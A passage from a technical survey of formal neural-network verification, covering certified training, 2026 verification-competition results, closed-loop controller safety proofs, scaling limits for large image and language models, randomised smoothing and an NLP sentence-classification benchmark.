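Networks trained only for accuracy commonly reach about 95% on CIFAR-10. On unaltered pictures, the CNN-7 trained for changes of 2/255 makes roughly three times as many mistakes as those networks, and the one trained for 8/255 makes more than eight times as many, misclassifying 43%. On TinyImageNet, ordinary residual networks trained from scratch reach roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 41% for certified training. Part of the difference comes from the simpler architecture, so these gaps overstate how much certified training reduces accuracy. Still, most applications could not accept a 43% error rate in exchange for proofs about changes that a person would barely notice.

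Timeouts were rarer for the larger changes on CIFAR-10, even though a larger neighbourhood normally leaves more neurons unstable. This is probably because robustness to larger changes requires a stronger emphasis on interval bounds during training. That emphasis makes the network easier to verify but less accurate.

The two networks for changes of 2/255 show how verification can limit certified accuracy. The wide network is more accurate on unaltered pictures, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. If both networks are robust on every picture for which verification timed out, the wide network is robust on 74.6% of pictures and the standard one on 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not determine this in the time allowed.

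### The instances that remain hard

Across all six networks, only 5% of the checks timed out (2,994 of 60,000), but those alone would take about 35 days of computing if run one after another. Developers who want to compare many training settings would need a similar amount of computing for each.

The competition used a small selection of these checks, chosen by how long α,β-CROWN had taken in its standard configuration. Each network contributed ten:

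| Original result | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Settled within 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| Settled in 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| Settled in 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timed out at 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts make up 30% of the selection, compared with 5% of all checks. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN again did best:

| Tool | Holds | Violated | Settled (of 60) |
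|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33.3% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 26.7% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18.3% |

The 63.3% measures performance on questions chosen to be difficult, so it is a poor estimate of the share of all pictures that a verifier can settle. The selection method also favours questions that are hard for α,β-CROWN in particular, which makes that verifier's lead more impressive.

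## Small controllers together with the systems they steer

A classifier's answer about one picture has no effect on the next picture. A controller's answer does affect its next input. A cruise controller, for example, reads the car's speed and the distance to the car in front, and outputs an acceleration, which changes the speed and distance it reads a moment later. If x_k is the state at step k, N is the network and F is a model of the physical system, then

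x_{k+1} = F(x_k, N(x_k)).

Open-loop verification checks N alone, while closed-loop verification checks the result of applying this equation repeatedly. Closed-loop tools have their own yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools competed on twelve benchmarks.

### Why correct single answers are not enough

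Reluplex proved for 42 ACAS Xu networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. Networks that advise a strong right turn after a strong left, and a strong left turn in all other cases, would satisfy the same property. But with new advice every second, a drone following them would alternate between turning 3 degrees left and 3 degrees back to the right, and would fly almost straight at the intruder.

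VerticalCAS, one of the closed-loop benchmarks, covers a whole encounter between two aircraft. It uses nine ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons each, one network for each possible previous advisory. Their inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Every second a network issues a new advisory, such as "do not climb", and the pilot responds with an acceleration. The property to verify is that the aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Whether it holds depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the pilot follows them.

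A study of cruise control shows the same gap in properties that engineers might actually write. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained three small ReLU networks to imitate a conventional cruise-control function and checked them with NeVer2. The inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance to it. There were three properties:

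- Range: the acceleration is always between −3 and 1 m/s².
- Near: if the distance is at least ε below the safe distance, the acceleration is not positive.
- Far: if the distance is at least ε above the safe distance, the acceleration is not negative.

These are the results of the exact analysis, which took less than a minute per question:

| Hidden neurons | Range | Near, ε = 0 | Near, ε = 20 | Far, ε = 0 | Far, ε = 20 |
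|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | holds | violated | violated | violated | holds |
| 70 | holds | violated | holds | violated | violated |
| 90 | holds | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Failures at ε = 0 are expected because both Near and Far apply at exactly the safe distance. The acceleration would have to be exactly 0 in every such state, which training will almost never achieve. With a tolerance of 20, only two of the six cases passed.

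The properties may also contain a mistake. The paper defines the safe distance by the car's own speed, but the printed formulas use the relative speed. As the paper defines relative speed, the required distance then shrinks as the cars approach each other faster. This may be only a misprint. If it isn't, we can learn little from the violations about how good the networks are.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that the car is safe, because a network that outputs 0 for every input satisfies all three properties but never brakes.

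### Enclosing all later states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system can be in one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for all the steps computed.

The difficulty is that each set is usually somewhat too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Take a system with one state variable, where

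x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k and u_k = −x_k/2.

A network with two ReLUs can compute this u exactly, as ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2). The state halves at every step, so the system settles at 0. Suppose it starts between −1 and 1. An analysis that bounds x and u separately finds that u lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the next state could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. The table shows how far from 0 the state can be:

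| Step | True limit | x and u bounded separately | u bounded by −x/2 ± 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.201 |

The second method would report possible danger in a stable system because it ignores that u always pushes against x. The last column includes this connection but allows an error of 0.1 in the bounds on u at each step. The total error stays bounded because the system shrinks old errors faster than new ones arrive. In a system that amplifies small differences, the errors grow until even good bounds eventually become useless.

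Closed-loop tools are therefore designed to track how the controller's output depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN group, bounds the output by linear functions of the state. It combines these bounds with Taylor models, which describe the physical motion by a polynomial plus an error interval. It can also split the initial set and analyse the parts in parallel.

The competition's cruise-control benchmark covers only five seconds, during which the controller acts 50 times. The car in front is 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down, and the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that a cruise controller's safety must not depend on the length of the trip.

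The result also depends on the model F. *NNV* (2020), which introduced the tool of that name, analysed a cruise controller trained on a linear model of the car. The controller worked well with that model, but every case came out as unsafe with a more realistic non-linear one. The non-linear analysis used overestimates, which can exaggerate a danger, though the paper treats the loss of safety as real. Timing also matters. In the 2025 closed-loop competition, one tool modelled the problems differently from the rest, which led to different results on two benchmarks, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

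### A function that falls at every step

The second route is to find a certificate, which is a function or set chosen so that a condition on a single step implies a property of all future steps. The verifier then has to prove only the single-step condition rather than follow the system through time, but it must do so for every state in a large region.

For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V. Write F(x) for the next state when the controller is in charge, and let 0 be the target state. The conditions are

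V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in the region.

V works like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the set of states with V(x) ≤ c lies inside the region, a system that starts in this set cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. If V and F are continuous and the set is closed and bounded, the state also approaches the target. In the example above, V(x) = |x| works, since |x/2| is less than |x| for every x except 0.

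V can be a neural network, which developers train together with the controller. If V, the controller and the model of the physical system are all ReLU networks, V(F(x)) − V(x) is the output of one larger ReLU network, and an ordinary verifier can check whether it is always negative.

The 2026 VNN-COMP had a benchmark of this kind, LSNC-ReLU, for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. Ladner and colleagues list it with six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of the 80 instances covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with a time limit of roughly half a minute:

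| Tool | Holds | Violated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 11% |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 10% |

No other tool proved a single instance, even though the network is tiny. Some entrants did not attempt the benchmark, but the condition is also hard to prove with loose bounds because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose F(x) = 0.9x and V(x) = |x|, on the ring where |x| is between 0.5 and 1. V falls by between 0.05 and 0.1. Bounding the two terms separately shows only that V(F(x)) is at most 0.9 and V(x) is at least 0.5, which leaves open a rise of up to 0.4. On the thinner ring from 0.95 to 1, the same method proves a fall of at least 0.05. With six inputs instead of one, a verifier may need to split the region into a great many thin pieces.

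A violation here means that V does not decrease at some state. The quadrotor may still be stable there, and a different V might prove it. The proofs concern a network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion, so applying them to the equations themselves would require a bound on the approximation error.

### A set that the system never leaves

Safety requires less than stability. The system doesn't have to settle anywhere, as long as it never reaches a forbidden state. The certificate for this is a set S of states that satisfies two conditions:

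1. S contains no forbidden state.
2. If x is in S, then F(x) is in S.

The second condition is forward invariance. Together they guarantee that a system starting in S stays safe forever.

The set of all states that are currently safe is usually not invariant. Suppose a car is closing in on another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, and B the largest rate at which braking can reduce v. A gap of one metre at a closing speed of 20 m/s is not yet a collision, but no controller can prevent one. A set that works for an approaching car is

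p > v²/(2B),

which means that the gap exceeds the braking distance. Full braking always keeps the car in this set, and gentler actions often do as well. For a gap of 65 metres, a closing speed of 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and one decision per second, the options look like this:

| Change in closing speed | Gap after 1 s | Braking distance then | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 m/s | 47.5 m | 22.5 m | yes |
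| 0 | 45 m | 40 m | yes |
| +1 m/s | 44.5 m | 44.1 m | yes |
| +2 m/s | 44 m | 48.4 m | no |

A trained neural network can also define the set S, as in the competition's cersyve benchmark. The benchmark combines the controller, the system's dynamics and the safety constraints into one ReLU network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must prove both conditions over the entire bounded state space. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck) settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six violations. Each control task has two versions of the certificate, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The even split would fit if every certificate failed before fine-tuning and held afterward, but the totals alone don't show this.

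### From a safe envelope to a network

Teuber and colleagues start from sets that control engineers already know. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

1. Prove that every controller that stays within certain limits is safe forever. These limits are the control envelope, like the "allowed" column above. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can reason about continuous motion and repeated decisions together.
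2. Translate the envelope into a condition on the network's input and output.
3. Use an open-loop verifier to prove that the network meets this condition for every state in the invariant set.

The verifier checks only one decision, so errors cannot accumulate. The first step, which doesn't involve the network, contains the argument about infinite time.

This makes the query harder, because the braking distance contains v² and most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues added a procedure that approximates the nonlinear constraints with linear ones and uses exact reasoning wherever the approximation leaves possible counterexamples. The procedure is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks. The general theory also covers sigmoid controllers, but does not guarantee that an algorithm can settle every question about them. On a vertical collision-avoidance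 benchmark for aircraft, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the regions with counterexamples in others.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express non-linear constraints directly, and the 2026 competition included a new benchmark called non-linear adaptive cruise control, with one network and 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues did not yet have a description of it, but they report these results:

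| Tool | Holds | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances and found only 16 violations, so it must have reported as proved at least one of the 17 instances where Vibecheck found a violation. The same goes for PyRAT. No tool received a penalty, probably because the disputed counterexample crossed the limit by no more than the small rounding tolerance that the rules allow.

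A proved envelope can also expose problems outside the network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a model of single-lane highway driving stays collision-free on trips of any length, even when reaction time and braking force vary. When they connected it to the case study's neural controller, they found that the written specification did not match the driving simulator. They tried to fix this but still found many counterexamples, and they take these as a sign of problems in the training environment.

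### Replacing the camera with a generator

All these controllers take a few measured quantities as input. A controller that steers by camera takes thousands of pixels, and nobody can write inequalities on those pixels that describe every picture a camera might take two metres left of a taxiway's centre line.

The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark uses a way around this, from earlier work by Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and others. The controller keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. In front of it sits a generator, a network that produces an artificial camera image from four numbers:

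- the aircraft's distance from the centre line
- its heading error
- two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8, which stand for changes in the surroundings.

The generator comes from a conditional GAN, a method that trains one network to produce images matching a given description while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the generator and the controller form a single network, so the verifier works with four inputs and treats the image as a hidden layer.

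The property connects back to reachability. The benchmark's proposers replace the controller with simple linear formulas, one for each part of the state space, and add a margin of error:

A·x + b + lower margin ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin.

If the verifier proves this, a closed-loop analysis can safely use the formula instead of the network. Nine tools gave the same answers for all 60 instances in 2026, with 59 properties holding and one violated, though the "holds" answers from one of the nine, SobolBox, are not proofs. In the violated case the margin is too small, so an analysis that relied on it could miss something the controller does.

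The proofs assume that, for every picture the real camera could take in a given state, the generator can produce an image that makes the controller respond in the same way. Two latent variables are unlikely to cover glare, snow and a baggage cart on the taxiway. Developers can test the assumption against real pictures but cannot prove it, because a proof would need a description of all possible pictures, and the generator was meant to replace such a description.

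Violations in a second benchmark, cGAN, can be ambiguous for the same reason. A generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved 8 of the 21 instances and found violations in 12. A violation may mean that the estimate is wrong, or that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

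### Why controllers suit verification

The cGAN networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, up to 18 times as many as the residual image classifiers in the competition, but only five inputs. The two leading tools settled 20 of the 21 instances. The small input ranges help, and so does the low number of inputs, because a verifier can divide up the input region as it does for ACAS Xu.

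With inputs such as distance and speed, engineers can also write properties about whole situations. The requirements often predate the network. For example, engineers already checked conventional controllers against braking distances and minimum aircraft separations, which come from physics and regulation.

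## Large image networks and language models

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, about twice as many as the largest cGAN network. It takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so it has 150,528 input values, compared with five for cGAN. Ladner and colleagues list 18 instances for it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. At least one entrant settled all 18 in 2026.

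### VGG16 with one changed pixel

The VGG16 properties concern local robustness. Some allow a single pixel to change, and others allow all 150,528 values to. The benchmark picks the pixels at random. Its description does not give the size of the changes, so it is unclear how these proofs compare with those for changes of 1/255 on smaller networks.

The single-pixel instances show why a huge network can be tractable. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, nearly all of them in thirteen convolutional layers. Each neuron in these layers gets its input from a 3-by-3 patch of the layer before, so a changed pixel affects only a small area at first:

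| Convolutional layer | ReLUs | ReLUs that one pixel can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,211,264 | 576 |
| 2 | 3,211,264 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 802,816 | 25,600 |
| 10 | 401,408 | 73,728 |
| 13 | 100,352 | 86,528 |

One pixel can affect only about 3% of the ReLUs in the whole network. The other 97% have constant inputs, so the verifier gets their values by running the network once. Many of the affected neurons also stay stable if the change is small.

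The parameter count overstates how hard the network is to verify, because about 124 million of the 138 million parameters are in the three fully connected layers at the end, which together have only 8,192 ReLUs.

A proof for one pixel covers only that pixel, but an attacker can choose any of the picture's 50,176 pixels or about 1.26 billion pairs. When all pixel values may change, any neuron can be affected, and most neurons can stay stable only if the allowed change is small.

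### An object detector with one correct box

An object detector labels and locates each object in a picture, so its output is much larger than that of a classifier, which gives the whole picture one label. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2, with a much smaller main network. It takes pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels and divides them into a 13-by-13 grid. For each grid cell it predicts five boxes, 845 in total, each with a position, a confidence score and scores for the possible classes.

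The property requires that, for every allowed change to the picture, at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence. A counterexample is a single change that makes every suitable box fail. Suppose one change makes box A fail and another makes box B fail, but no change makes both fail. The property holds, but a verifier that tries to prove each box robust separately could not prove it.

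The property is also weak from a driver's point of view. A detector can satisfy it and still report a second object that isn't there, as long as the correct box is present. The property applies to the network's raw output, before the usual step that merges overlapping boxes.

α,β-CROWN left 209 regular instances unsettled in 2026, and at least 201 of them belong to other benchmarks. It must therefore have settled at least 64 of the 72 YOLO instances, though this doesn't show how many were proofs.

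### What gets harder with size

Four obstacles make it hard to extend these results to larger regions or models. One is the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu but 2^150,528 for VGG16, which has more than 45,000 digits. Splitting the input region is therefore infeasible for VGG16 unless only a few input values can change.

Splitting on neurons instead is hard because large networks can have so many unstable ones. The large digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 312 unstable neurons. If 1% of VGG16's ReLUs were unstable, there would be about 136,000. Language models often have no stable neurons in this sense, because their activation functions are curved. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, uses GELU, which no finite number of splits can make exactly linear. It has 36,864 GELU neurons for every token, or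 more than 737,000 for a text of 20 tokens.

Bounds also loosen with depth. Take a layer with two inputs that computes

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Two such layers in a row return the original inputs. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this, so its ranges grow by a factor of √2 per layer. After 12 layers, they are 64 times too wide. Linear bounds would be exact in this example because it has no activation functions. In a real network, though, each layer adds approximation errors, and later layers can amplify them.

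Memory is the last obstacle. A star set stores one column of numbers for each input that can vary. After VGG16's first layer, a full matrix takes about 39 megabytes if one pixel's three colour values can vary, and 1.9 terabytes if all 150,528 input values can. The graphics processors in the competition have at most 24 gigabytes. Most entries are zero at this point, so a tool can save memory by storing only the nonzero ones. The team behind nnenum, a star-set tool, improved this method for 2026. It saves less memory in deeper layers, where each neuron depends on a larger part of the image.

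### Zonotopes for language models

GPT-2 small has slightly fewer parameters than VGG16. Current models are far larger. Mistral reported in October 2026 that its open model Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 7,600 times as many as VGG16. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 87 of the competition's largest graphics processors.

Work on language models usually gives up completeness and relies on sets that are easy to compute with. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both use zonotopes, sets of the form

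c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with every β between −1 and 1.

The vectors g are called generators. A zonotope is a star set whose variables have no constraints other than their ranges. The tool computes weighted sums exactly, as it does with star sets. It approximates each activation function linearly and adds an error term, which becomes a new generator.

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) with x between −1 and 1, the two neurons become

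x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4 and x/4 + 1/16 ± 3/16.

Their difference is at most 0.875, a tighter bound than the 1 from intervals but looser than the 0.75 from triangles. The zonotope began with one generator and now has three. In GPT-2 small, every GELU neuron that can vary would add a generator, and attention would add more. Tools limit the number by merging small generators into plain intervals, which loses information about how the errors are related.

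Developers of existing verifiers are also working on language models. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper from the NeuralSAT team cited by Ladner and colleagues, works towards a set representation for large GPT models.

### From one sentence to a neighbourhood

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. For example, researchers have found attention heads in GPT-2 small that pick out the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Such findings come from individual sentences. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether these findings still hold when the numbers that represent the sentence change slightly.

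They check three properties of a head:

- whether the same tokens keep receiving the most attention
- whether chosen tokens together always receive at least a given share
- how concentrated the attention is.

Attention weights always add up to 1, and using this fact makes some proofs possible that fail without it. Suppose the bounds for three tokens are

- token 1: 0.5 to 0.7
- token 2: 0.3 to 0.5
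- token 3: 0.2 to 0.4.

Token 1 always has the largest weight. The weights sum to 1, and token 1's is at least 0.5 and token 3's at least 0.2, so token 2's is at most 0.3. Bounds computed separately for each token miss this, because they allow tokens 1 and 2 to both have a weight of 0.5.

The sets that Zhang and colleagues use also keep products of two varying quantities as products, whereas verifiers normally bound them with planes. If x lies between −1 and 1, those planes allow x·x to be as low as −1, while a representation that keeps the square rules out negative values. On a small transformer, keeping products let them certify an average of 28 percentage points more of the first-layer attention patterns than CROWN did.

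An earlier study had identified attention heads 1 and 10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. With the representation unchanged, head 10 behaved as expected on all 60 and head 1 on 36. When every number in the representation could change by up to 0.0005, they certified head 10 on all 60 sentences and head 1 on only one. At 0.001, they still certified head 10 on 95% of the sentences, but at 0.002 it failed too.

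Loose bounds could explain some of the failures, but the method still proved much less about head 1 than about the other head. The two heads probably do differ in robustness, given that head 1 was much less reliable to begin with.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. These neighbourhoods are too small for any word to turn into another, so each contains only one actual sentence, the original.

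The largest model tested was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. Verification succeeded in 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Random sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases, so the true share of cases without a violation could be anywhere between 41.1% and 90.9%.

Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound, but the ones that span several layers depend on an error term estimated from samples. They multiply the estimate by 1.5 or 2 as a safety margin and report no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof. They also give a formula for a guaranteed limit on the error. On a four-layer transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that limit, so a fully proved error term would have been at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

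### Replacing a transformer with an automaton

Another approach is to replace the model with something that already has good verification methods. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighted automata. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it processes a text token by token, and each move has a weight. Multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding the products gives a number for the text, such as its probability.

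The conversion starts with a transformer that has a single attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average over all earlier tokens, and a recurrent network can compute the same average one token at a time. It stores two things: g, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials so far, and f, the average so far. When a token with score s and value v arrives, they become

g′ = ln(e^g + e^s) and f′ = σ(s − g)·v + σ(g − s)·f.

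For example, two tokens with scores 0 and ln 3 should have weights 1/4 and 3/4. If their values are 1 and 5, f starts at 1 and becomes 5 · 3/4 + 1 · 1/4 = 4, which is the correct average. As printed, the construction then divides by e^g, which would give 1. The average is already normalised, so leaving out this division fixes the problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the scores depend on the last token, which a recurrent network has not processed when it starts. In the one-layer model that Agarwal and colleagues define, the network could keep a separate pair (g, f) for every possible last token, or 32,000 pairs for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. This doesn't work for a second layer, because the scores there depend on the whole preceding text.

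The next step turns the recurrent network into an automaton, using a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined. If the table has rank r, meaning that r rows are enough to build all the others as weighted sums, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model. For instance, if the model gives a text of n identical letters probability 1/2^(n+1), each row is half the previous one, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough.

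Real tables are infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of the beginnings and endings and keep only the most important part of the table. This makes the automaton an approximation. Even with a limit of two tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 gives more than a billion rows and as many columns, and filling the table would take about 10^18 runs of the model. The method as described is practical only for very small vocabularies.

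They also propose a statistical test that needs only samples of a model's output. It checks, with a chosen confidence, whether the model's distribution over texts is within a distance ε of an automaton's. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts. If it is at most 0.02, the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to any set of texts differ by at most 0.01.

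Even if an analysis proves that the automaton never produces a forbidden text, the language model could still do so in 1% of its answers. The proof may be useful as a statement about average behaviour, but it's much weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu. It is also little evidence of how the model will respond to an attacker's prompts, since they may be very unlike the texts in the sample.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that brute force cannot fill this gap, because a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 texts that are 20 tokens long. They argue that verification needs sets of texts with structure that a method can exploit, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

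### Proofs about parts of a model

Another option is to divide the network, as *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) does. The verifier proves that the first part's output always satisfies some condition, then assumes that condition to prove the property for the second part. Together, the two proofs cover the whole network, and the verifier never has to handle all of it at once.

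The condition is hard to choose. In the running example, suppose the first part is the two ReLUs, with outputs y₁ and y₂, and the second part is the subtraction. The condition y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1/2 immediately proves that the output stays within the limit of 0.6. The separate interval bounds on y₁ and y₂ are also true, but they allow an output of 1. For a language model with thousands of numbers passing between layers, nobody can write such a condition by hand.

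Some researchers prove properties of only one part of a network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports proofs for small circuits inside transformers. At GPT-2 scale, it covers only one task, closing quotations. The researchers constructed and calibrated the verified circuit themselves, and GPT-2's own mechanism for the task remains in the model alongside it.

The proof applies to a declared set of prompts, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set. The proof also compares only selected candidate tokens, so the full model might prefer some other token. The result is exact and useful for understanding a small piece of behaviour, but it cannot support a claim about the model's safety.

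### Guarantees from random samples

Sampling avoids all four obstacles because it only requires running the network. If 459 random inputs from a region all satisfy a property, then with 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of the inputs in that region violate it. (If 1% did, the chance of drawing 459 samples without a violation would be 0.99^459, which is just under 1%.) The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network.

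NNV and n2v, its Python successor, use a related technique called conformal inference for networks that are too large for their exact methods. If 1,000 inputs are drawn at random in the same way, each is equally likely to produce the largest output, so the last output has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the other 999. The technique uses this to compute a range that will contain the output for a new random input with high probability.

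This kind of guarantee allows violations. The network g from the first section breaks its limit of 0.6 for x between 0.703 and 0.707, which is 0.2% of the input range. A test of 459 random samples has a 40% chance of missing this interval. The resulting claim that fewer than 1% of inputs violate the property would be correct, even though the property does not hold for every input.

For images, the gap between random and deliberate changes is much larger. Suppose a function adds up 150,528 values, each with weight 1 or −1, and every value moves up or down by ε. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 388ε. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can move it by 150,528ε. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to study sensor noise, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker.

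### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does protect against deliberate changes, by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the original network returns that label with a probability of at least p > 1/2, the smoothed label stays the same for every change whose total length is less than

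R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that return the label with probability p, the most fragile one divides the input space with a flat boundary. Moving the input a distance r straight towards that boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than R.

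Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. If all noisy copies receive the same label, the radius for σ = 0.25 at 99.9% confidence is:

| Noisy copies | p is at least | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.95 covers almost any change to a single colour value. If all 150,528 values in a VGG16 picture change by the same amount, the same radius covers a change of only 0.0025 to each value, which is less than 1/255. The number of inputs matters here too, even though the method doesn't use the network's internal structure.

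The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It has a small chance of being wrong because p is an estimate. Computing it takes up to 100,000 runs of the network for one picture, and the noise usually lowers accuracy. But the method works for any architecture that can be run often enough.

*CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A small change in the input can switch a token to a different subnetwork, so the output may jump. Such jumps complicate bound propagation, as they do in networks with sign neurons, but the smoothing formula doesn't require the original network to be continuous.

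Smoothing counts the answers from repeated noisy runs and certifies the majority answer. This is straightforward when a language model sorts reviews into positive and negative. When it writes a paragraph, two noisy runs will rarely produce the same text, so there is no majority answer to certify unless another step sorts the texts into a few categories.

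## What to prove when the input is a sentence

A network small enough for exact verification can sort sentences into two categories, which is a much simpler task than writing them. The competition's safeNLP benchmark consists of questions about such networks. The best verifiers now answer all of them, but what the answers mean for actual sentences is much less clear.

### From a sentence to a box

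The benchmark covers two kinds of request that a chatbot should recognise. In one, the user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the paper proposing the benchmark cites EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. In the other, the user asks for medical advice, which a chatbot may need to decline to give.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe the method behind it:

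1. Take a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generate variants of it. Some contain typing errors, some change the grammar ("if you were a chatbot"), and some are complete rephrasings by another language model.
2. Use Sentence-BERT, a transformer, to turn each variant into a vector of 30 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should end up close together.
3. For each of the 30 numbers, find the smallest and largest value among the variants. These 30 ranges define a box.
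4. Ask a verifier whether a small classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

The classifier has 128 hidden ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026, with a limit of 20 seconds per box:

| Tool | Holds | Violated | Settled (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 96.9% |
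| Bright | 278 | 659 | 86.8% |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 76.2% |

The benchmark's description mentions two networks, one for chatbot questions and one for medical questions, but the competition's statistics count only one, so the totals can't be split by topic.

All 1,080 properties require the label "positive", which means that the user is asking about the chatbot's identity or a medical matter. A network that always outputs "positive" would therefore satisfy them all.

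### Points without sentences, and sentences outside the box

A small example with two numbers per sentence shows what can go wrong. Suppose three wordings of a question have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the classifier answers "positive" when

1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

is above zero. All three wordings score 1.5. The box around them allows both numbers to range from 1 to 3, so it includes the corner (1, 3), where the score is −0.5. A verifier correctly reports a violation, but there may be no sentence anywhere near that corner.

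With 30 numbers per sentence, almost the whole box is like this. A sentence and six variants give seven points, which span at most six dimensions, while the box extends in all 30 and has about a billion corners. Nobody can simply translate a violating point back into words, because Sentence-BERT only converts words into numbers.

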